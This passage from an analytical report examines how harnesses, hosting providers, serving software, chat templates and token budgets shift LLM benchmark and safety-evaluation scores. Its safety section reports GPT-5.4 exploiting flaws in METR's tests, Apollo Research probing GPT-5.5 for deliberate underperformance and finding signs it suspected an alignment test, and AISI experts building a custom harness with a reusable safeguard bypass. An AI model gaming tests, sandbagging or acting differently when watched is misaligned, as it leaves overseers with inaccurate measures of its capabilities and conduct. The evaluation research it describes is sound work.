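Harmony also puts the reasoning effort in the system message, as a line such as "Reasoning: high". Without this line, gpt-oss reasons at medium effort.

If a tester sends gpt-oss a question in ChatML, the software will probably split the unfamiliar markers into pieces of ordinary text. The model then receives the question surrounded by odd punctuation, with no familiar sign of where the question ends or its own reply should begin. OpenAI (2025) warns in its guide to the harmony format that gpt-oss will not work correctly without it. Even the supplied template can contain mistakes. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists differences between the template published with gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's specification,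 mostly in how the template handles tools.

Leaving out a model's chat template can distort comparisons between models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested three chat-trained models on screening job applications, first with plain text and then with each model's own template. With the templates, the validity score rose from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma-2-2B, which reduced Llama's lead over Gemma from 0.335 to 0.205.

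However, models sometimes do better without the developer's template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on 200 mathematics questions, usually substantially. Each prompt included a solved example. As with the Qwen mathematics models, testers have to try a model with and without the template to find out which works better.

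### The same model from different hosts

In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on several hosts, running the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores from the first round and from an update a few days later.

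| Host | First results (%) | 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3 |

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, so its score arguably belongs to a different model. Azure scored low because its old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, ignored the reasoning-effort setting. Every request to Azure therefore ran at medium effort, while the test used high effort elsewhere. Updating vLLM raised Azure's median by 13.3 points, or four questions.

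In December 2025, Epoch AI found a similar fault in OpenRouter, a service it used to forward requests to some hosts. OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120b scored the same there at low, medium and high effort. This may or may not be the cause of Amazon's score in August, which Willison could not explain. Such a fault lowers the score of gpt-oss at high effort but doesn't affect models without that setting.

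Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct four times each on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the host. Every model's scores differed between hosts, some more than others. Epoch AI traced several kinds of error.

| Error | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Refused requests because of rate limits, mainly for GLM-4.6 | DeepInfra, Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, SiliconFlow |
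| Returned empty or incomplete replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Fireworks (through OpenRouter), Mancer |
| Cut off replies at a lower token limit than advertised | Cerebras, Friendli, SiliconFlow |
| Had a token limit too low for gpt-oss-120b on this test | Cerebras, Novita, SiliconFlow |

A few requests also exceeded a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it ran out of tokens. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It does not normally do this in its published benchmarks, but it wanted to measure how much trouble hosts cause. The scores therefore reflect both how reliable a host is and how well it runs the model.

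The token limits are the clearest example of a condition that favors some models over others. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, presumably mostly for reasoning. A lower limit would cut it off before it answered but wouldn't affect a model that answers briefly. Epoch AI excluded hosts whose limits were too low, so its scores don't include this effect. One of them was Cerebras, which had shared first place on AIME in August. Evidently a host can work well for one test and be unsuitable for another, unless Cerebras changed its limit in the meantime.

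Hosts also ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models often have bugs that developers and hosts fix over time, so a comparison made soon after a release may disadvantage the newer model.

Hosting companies have continued to differ in how they offer models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that those with equally long lists of open models can offer different variants, context lengths and protocols. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a DeepInfra version of Kimi K2.6 that stores each number in four bits and a GMI version that uses eight. Using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can reduce its accuracy.

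### The same weights in different software

The cause of a difference between commercial hosts is hard to isolate. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on their own hardware. They kept the weights, prompts and temperature the same and changed only the serving program. The table compares Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, with the reference program on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

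| Model | Reference (%) | Ollama (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.5 | 61.9 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 74.3 | −9.9 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4 | 94.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.8 | +0.1 |

Qwen3 4B leads the DeepSeek model by 12.4 points in the reference program and by 28.9 in Ollama. Most of that 16.5-point increase comes from two defaults. One is that Ollama added a marker for the beginning of the text, even though the researchers had already applied the correct template. Removing the marker raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. It didn't change the score of Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use that marker.

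Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. Turning it off raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points but Llama's by only 1.7. A model that reasons at length has to repeat numbers and phrases, so the penalty would plausibly harm it most.

Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected such defaults, because programs round numbers and order calculations differently. Individual optimisations changed GPQA-Diamond scores by up to about 3.5 points, or seven questions, but none consistently raised or lowered them.

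Rankings were fairly stable because most of the models' scores were far apart. Of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, 19 ranked the models in the same order as the reference program. In the other, two models swapped places on GPQA-Diamond because of a single question. Such reversals would be more likely among closely matched models, and readers often can't check for them. Of 2,257 research papers that ran open models locally but released no code, only 36% named the program they used.

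### Why the common interface isn't neutral

Many harnesses reach every model through Chat Completions, an interface that OpenAI designed for chatbots. Other companies offer "OpenAI-compatible" versions, so a tester can switch models by changing little more than the model name and the address. Using the same interface does not necessarily treat models equally, because Chat Completions predates reasoning models. OpenAI's version does not keep a model's private reasoning between calls, according to *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025).

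*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of Chinese open models, expresses the difference as two rules for updating the history H after each step. In simplified form, they are

Retained: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + rₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Discarded: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Here r is the reasoning, a is the action, o is the tool's output, and the plus sign means appending. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness applied the second rule to GPT-5.6 Sol.

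OpenAI's newer Responses API can retain the reasoning. OpenAI reports that switching to it improved results on SWE-bench by 3% with the same prompt and setup. Epoch AI describes the improvement as up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. Coffey and Mital report a 5% improvement for GPT-5 on tau-bench, a test in which an agent serves a customer played by a second model, and attribute all of it to retained reasoning.

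MiniMax (2025) reports much larger effects for its M2 model.

| Benchmark | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning retained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (successor to tau-bench) | 64.0 | 87.0 | 23.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |

MiniMax's 23-point difference is between retaining and discarding earlier reasoning, though Epoch AI describes it as the difference between MiniMax's own interface and standard Chat Completions. MiniMax's OpenAI-compatible interface now has an extra field for the reasoning, so a harness using that interface can still get the higher score if it sends the field back. MiniMax doesn't give the number of runs, and it has a commercial interest in steering users to its own service. But a 23-point gain is hard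 to dismiss as noise, and OpenAI's gains are consistent with it.

The unfairness arises because companies treat reasoning differently. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret, so a harness that uses Chat Completions can't return it. Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen supply reasoning that the harness can put back into the history. The same harness can therefore preserve some models' reasoning but not others'. Whether it does depends on its author, and MiniMax found that many applications left the reasoning out even when the interface supported it.

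Retaining all reasoning for every model would introduce a different assumption. OpenAI says to keep gpt-oss's reasoning while the model is using tools but drop it after the final answer. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v4-Flash also retains reasoning only when tools are involved. In the same study, average scores fell on three of four tasks when Qwen3.8-Flash's reasoning was retained throughout conversations without tools.

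OpenAI has since made its older interface, Chat Completions, unsuitable for testing its newer models as agents. From GPT-5.4 onwards, Chat Completions allows tool calls only with reasoning turned off, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 requires the Responses API for any tool calls. GPT-6.2 also doesn't accept a temperature setting or return token probabilities, so testers can't give it the same temperature as other models or use likelihood scoring. The Responses API drops GPT-6.2's reasoning if the harness edits earlier parts of the conversation, so a harness that shortens old tool outputs to save space could lose that reasoning by accident.

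A model may also score differently through an API than in a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and the gap varied by system and benchmark. The companies don't reveal exactly which model version answers in the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from comparing different versions. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests did not reliably close the gap.

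### Faults and assumptions

Some of these problems are plain faults, such as losing a reasoning-effort setting or cutting off a reply below the advertised limit. Faults can favour some models, as Ollama's extra marker did, but they can be fixed without debating fairness or how models should work. Chat Completions, however, discards old reasoning by design. This worked for earlier chatbots, but it becomes a model-specific assumption when the harness applies it to models that rely on their earlier reasoning.

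vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case that involved both. Its author ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in vLLM on a set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, but vLLM produced only 218. Two faults corrupted the prompt:

- vLLM did not pass on the setting that adds the cue for the assistant's reply, because Kimi's template had not declared it openly. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the text without calling a tool.
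- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template inserted the computer code for that list into the conversation.

The third problem came from a naming convention. Kimi's format labels earlier tool calls in the style "functions.search:0". When the history came from another system and used labels such as "search:0", Kimi sometimes copied that style in a new call, and vLLM rejected the call. Moonshot's service silently renames the labels before they reach the model.

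After the repairs, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with the Enforcer, which blocks tokens that would name an unavailable tool. Inventing tools is a weakness of the model, so running Kimi without the Enforcer isn't a fault. But Moonshot's perfect score reflects both the model and the Enforcer.

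### Checking the hosts

The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test that compares hosts with Moonshot's own service. It measures how often a host's tool calls have the required structure, and how closely the host agrees with Moonshot about when to call a tool. The second measure is an F1 score. If P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made, then

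F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's choices are partly random, so repeated runs of Kimi K2 0905 on Moonshot's own service matched only 84% of the time on average. Moonshot therefore accepts any match rate above 80%. The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Host or software | Tool calls | Valid structure (%) | Agreement, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100.0 | Reference |
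| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100.0 | At least 80 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0 | At least 80 |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0 | At least 80 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5 | 50.6 |

Groq's calls were all well formed, but it often called tools at different times than Moonshot did. vLLM called them at the right times but produced many invalid calls. Four hosts and another serving program, SGLang, had almost the same share of valid calls as vLLM, between 72% and 73%, possibly just because they lacked an Enforcer.

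Other developers have adopted similar checks. According to Willison, OpenAI published a compatibility test for gpt-oss in August 2025. EvalScope, another evaluation library, offers Moonshot's test through its *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

Moonshot released a broader version of its test with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons, and checks that the harness returns earlier reasoning. The new test has six parts, including image questions, a coding benchmark and AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose errors that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

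Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement gives scores only for its own service, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025. If a host matches these scores, testers have good reason to trust that it runs Kimi as Moonshot intends. Comparing Kimi with another company's model may still be unfair, because Moonshot's service includes the renamed labels and other help designed for Kimi, and the other model's host may not provide similar help.

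## Safety evaluations: when an unsuitable harness hides a capability

Developers and governments also test whether models are dangerous, for example whether one could carry out a cyberattack without human help. In these tests, a harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change the ranking, but it may put a dangerous model below the level at which its developer would take precautions.

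A model that completes a task can do so under at least one set of conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, have refused the task or have been run in an unsuitable harness. A low score can therefore give false reassurance. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. OpenAI also recommends presenting the score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out.

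High scores can mislead too. OpenAI describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.4 on tasks of different lengths. At first the model seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. Reviewers can find false successes like these by reading the test records, but the records of a failed run don't show what the model would have done in a better harness.

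### A simulated attack with a token limit

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, undefended corporate network. The range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in AISI's cyber range tests by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

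*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results on this range for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

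A token limit can also affect some models more than others. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on shorter cyber tasks. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra budget, while those released that month kept improving. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A low limit therefore understates the capabilities of the newest models most, and testers know least about the dangers of these models.

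In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, so testers can't simply keep raising the budget until the score stops rising.

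Still, both evaluators and serious attackers could afford a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt with this limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis would cost about $3,550 per model.

McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets also helped on difficult tests of mathematics, general knowledge and command-line work. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. The cyber results may therefore be a poor predictor of dangers in fields where feedback is slow, such as laboratory biology.

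The budget also matters less if the harness can't use it. AISI's harness used compaction, which summarises older messages when a long run fills the model's context window. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges with compaction. Without compaction, a tester might give the model a generous budget and still underestimate its capability. This result covers one OpenAI model, so it doesn't show whether performance would drop less for other companies' models.

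### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

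P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. It then has a one-in-three chance on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

OpenAI cites METR's work as a good example of a fixed setup, because models face the same tasks, scoring and method of analysis. But the harness can differ between models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try each model on a small set of development tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix obvious problems. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set.

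METR has mostly used two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a basic agent loop. Triframe adds steps before each action, in which one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, according to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). If so, using either harness for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

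METR's approach resembles the OLMES rule of keeping each model's better score, but METR chooses the harness on separate tasks, so a lucky result on the test itself can't influence the choice. However, a small development set may not be enough to tell which harness is better for long tasks.

### Moving the tests to new software

In January 2026, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To measure the effect of the move, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both and reported the results in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

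| 50% time horizon (minutes) | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Both are OpenAI models and the other three are Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that Vivaria suited OpenAI's models, because two models picked at random from the five would both be OpenAI's one time in ten.

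A second comparison makes a lasting advantage less likely. METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on its revised set of tasks and found that each model had very similar time horizons in Vivaria and Inspect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 1.7 times Claude's in Vivaria but 1.3 times in Inspect. On the revised tasks, it was about 2.1 times Claude's in both.

The revised tasks had a larger effect than the new software. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

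Even the revised set was too easy for the strongest models. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

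### Would the developers' own harnesses do better?

Some people doubt METR's results because it mostly uses its own harnesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put great effort into Claude Code and Codex. METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and comparing the time horizons with its earlier results. It then resampled the data many times to see how often each harness would give the longer time horizon.

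Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the horizon. This contrasts with AISI's cyber results and is another reason not to assume that all kinds of task benefit equally from a larger budget.

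METR's staff noticed behaviors that may have limited the models' performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work for the user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes wrote a plan and followed it to the end even after finding that the solution was poor. People usually work alongside these products and correct them, but METR's tasks have no human user.

The comparison is limited because METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be better suited to Codex. The METR researcher who ran the tests doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but an error of that size would matter in a safety evaluation. The adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex also had some minor flaws, and METR thinks small changes to them could have produced moderately better results.

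*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reported a similar result with newer models on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% intervals for the difference (developer's harness minus neutral) were −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT, so moderate effects in either direction remain possible.

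The near-tie for Claude may also hide a difference between types of task. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from software projects but led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so a new study would need to confirm the difference. If one does, a tester who compared harnesses on one type of task could choose the harness that hides more of the model's ability on the other.

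Arjmandi found a more direct example of a hidden capability in 81 runs that the time limit cut short. In 22 of them, the agent had already produced a working solution. Counting every interrupted run as a failure would have missed these solutions.

### Limits that hide the speed of progress

AISI also measures time horizons, using cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. It limits these runs to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness so that results are comparable over time, though it accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

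AISI has since shown that the token limit also affects the measured trend. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from about two hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days with the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days with the lower one. A government that relied on tests with the lower limit would underestimate both what the models can do and how quickly they are improving.

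The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite AISI described earlier takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The limit therefore lowered GPT-5.5's score on the sixth task but not Mythos Preview's.

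The best budget therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Tests with AISI's small budget can track progress under one set of conditions, but they can't show that a model is safe. AISI now tests models with several budgets and is trying to find out how large a budget must be before adding tokens no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. They warn that even a shared harness with a large budget may not bring out everything a model can do.

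### Codex as a minimum

In May 2026, OpenAI said it was asking outside evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, as "a common floor", when they test what its models can do. Evaluators can also use other harnesses. OpenAI argues that its users are likely to rely on Codex, so testing only through a stripped-down interface could miss what the model does in practice.

The results from CAIS and ARC-AGI-3 support this concern, since OpenAI's models did much worse in minimal harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by the Terminal-Bench team, reports a similar gap. With the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the simple command-line harness that CAIS used. Most of the gap closed when the models had more time, which suggests that Codex made them faster more than it enabled them to do new tasks. Allowing longer runs in the simple harness is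 therefore a second way to avoid underestimating a model.

These results don't contradict METR's. Codex did much better than a bare command line with a short time limit, but no better than Triframe, a far more elaborate harness. Codex is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it may not bring out a model's best performance. If evaluators run Codex alongside their own harness and report the higher score, the requirement can't lower their estimate. But an evaluator with little time or money might run only Codex and skip a harness that would have revealed more.

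People who want to misuse a model aren't limited to the standard version of Codex. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that made their attack more effective. A baseline measured in the standard product therefore reflects ordinary use better than use by a skilled attacker.

The main objection is that OpenAI would be helping to design the tests of its own models. A developer may have a commercial interest in its models scoring low on dangerous capabilities, yet OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance. OpenAI can also influence the published results. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information.

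This is a reason for evaluators to keep control of the final choice of harness, but not to avoid Codex. Its command-line version is open source, so they can inspect the code and compare it with their own harness. Using Codex also lets them benefit from the developer's knowledge of features, such as compaction, that an outsider might not know the model needs.

OpenAI's suggestion that evaluators could also use Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents is harder to defend. METR notes that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, so running every company's model in it might put competitors at a disadvantage. This problem doesn't arise when evaluators use Codex to test only OpenAI's models.

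### Tests of what a model tends to do

Some safety tests measure a model's tendencies, such as whether it is honest or complies with harmful requests. In these tests, it is better to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the model than to look for its best performance, because a harness that makes a model unusually honest may reveal little about how honest it is in normal use. If the concern is deliberate misuse, testers should instead look for the worst behaviour that a determined user could produce.

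There is little evidence on how harnesses affect these tests. In its advice to evaluators, OpenAI does not settle the question and calls for more research. It adds that a harness that supports longer tasks may also change what kinds of unintended behaviour a model shows.

The way a harness presents and reads answers could plausibly affect honesty scores, as it does knowledge scores. Parupudi's original option order for TruthfulQA put every correct answer first, so a model that tended to choose the first option would have looked more truthful than it was.

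A harness can also make a model look harmless by preventing it from finishing a harmful task. In the following invented example, two models attempt such a task equally often, but the harness suits model A better.

| Invented results from 100 runs | Attempts | Successes per attempt | Completed harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Model B | 40 | 50% | 20 |

A tester who counted only completed tasks would report that B is much less inclined to do harm. Counting attempts as well would show that the models have the same tendency and that B could become more dangerous in a better harness.

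Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or prevent its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly, so it showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. The good behaviour may therefore not carry over to situations where the model does not suspect a test.

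Apollo's experiment varied the information the model had about its situation but kept the harness the same. METR observed that GPT-5 in Codex spoke to a nonexistent user, which suggests that a harness may also influence whether a model thinks it is being tested. Researchers could check this by running the same scenario in two harnesses and comparing how often the model mentions being tested, attempts the harmful action and completes it.

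## Proposed remedies: one harness, tuned harnesses or full disclosure

Evaluators can deal with model-specific assumptions in four main ways: run every model in one standardized harness, tune the setup to each model, test every model in several harnesses, or publish the whole setup beside the score. Which option is suitable depends on the claim they want to support.

### Three claims and the harness each needs

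In its May 2026 guide for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different harness for each. The table's last column gives the conclusion each test can support.

| Claim | Recommended harness | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest performance | The best setup that a capable user could reasonably put together, including tools and budget | The system can do at least this much. A failure applies only to this harness and budget. |
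| Controlled comparison | One shared harness, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | One model did better than another under these conditions. |
| Robustness of safeguards | Whatever harness the relevant kind of attacker would build | The safeguards withstood, or failed to withstand, an attacker with these skills and this budget. |

Using a score from one kind of test to support another kind of claim causes problems. If a tester runs Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, each tuned for its best performance, OpenAI advises labelling the result as a comparison of systems. The result can help a customer choose between the two products, but a company with its own harness can't tell from it which model would do better there.

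In tests of safeguards, a weak attack can make a system look safer than it is. The custom harness that AISI's experts built to attack GPT-5.5 kept a reusable bypass pattern in place across messages, which single-prompt tests would have missed. An unrealistically large attack budget exaggerates the danger. OpenAI therefore suggests considering the expected cost per successful attack, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $10 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, which many attackers could afford despite the low success rate.

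### One standardized harness

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) argues that fair comparisons between models require one fixed harness. It shows how much existing harnesses differ. BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, has a prompt of about 200 words that only sets the output format. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose agent library, has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a procedure for making and revising plans. If two models receive such different instructions, the difference between their scores partly reflects the instructions.

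Under the one-harness proposal, each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, but the surrounding instructions, memory format and handling of tool calls would be the same everywhere, with smolagents as the reference version. Developers could still build their products however they liked. The standard would have numbered versions, and nobody would compare scores from different ones.

Zhu and colleagues would also freeze the environment. BrowseComp, a web research test, uses the live web. When other researchers saved a copy of the pages, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. A model tested late could therefore score lower than one tested early for reasons unrelated to its ability. Testing every model on the same saved copy removes this problem.

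A fixed harness also removes one source of error exactly, but it leaves another. Each score can be written as

B(M,H) = μ + m(M) + h(H) + i(M,H)

where μ is the overall average, m is the effect of the model, h is the effect of the harness and i is the interaction between them. If models A and B both run in harness H, A's lead is

B(A,H) − B(B,H) = [m(A) − m(B)] + [i(A,H) − i(B,H)]

The harness effect h(H) cancels out because it is the same for both models. The last bracket is the advantage this harness gives A, and a tester with only one harness can't separate it from the difference in ability. In the 3 × 3 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, GLM-5.1 was 0.8 points behind GPT-5.4 on average but 2.0 points ahead in the fullest harness. Standardizing on that harness would have moved GLM up by 2.8 points relative to GPT.

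Zhu and colleagues compare their framework to a wind tunnel, where engineers test every wing at the same air density and speed. The objection applies there too, because a wing designed for slow flight may beat another at low speed and lose to it at high speed. The engineers have to decide which speed matters. Zhu and colleagues also cite the testing of graphics processors on a fixed platform with a fixed driver. But processors from competing manufacturers need different drivers, so part of that setup has to vary with the product.

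Using an identical harness for every model may not be possible either. OpenAI's interface rejects a type of tool parameter that Google's Gemini accepts, while Gemini forbids some keywords in tool descriptions. The harness's author has to limit every tool to what all the companies allow or write a separate version for each company. Smolagents uses a model's built-in format for tool calls if there is one, and otherwise searches the model's text for a call. When it searches the text, whether a misplaced comma counts as a failure depends on how strict the parser is.

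Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as common harnesses because developers optimise such products for their own models, as METR noted of Codex. Smolagents does not belong to such a developer, but its instructions and memory format may still be closer to some models' training than to others'. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has run several benchmarks in a generalist harness based on smolagents, and Zhu and colleagues cite this as evidence that their plan is feasible. But a neutral harness can also be a poor one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only half as much in the generalist harness as in SWE-Agent.

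They accept some loss of realism and compare their tests to a written exam, arguing that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a clear counterexample, since GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 17.5% in one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and 98.0% in the other. A single standardized harness can support a controlled comparison if the harness is named as part of the result, but it is a poor basis for saying what a model can't do.

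### Tuning the setup to each model

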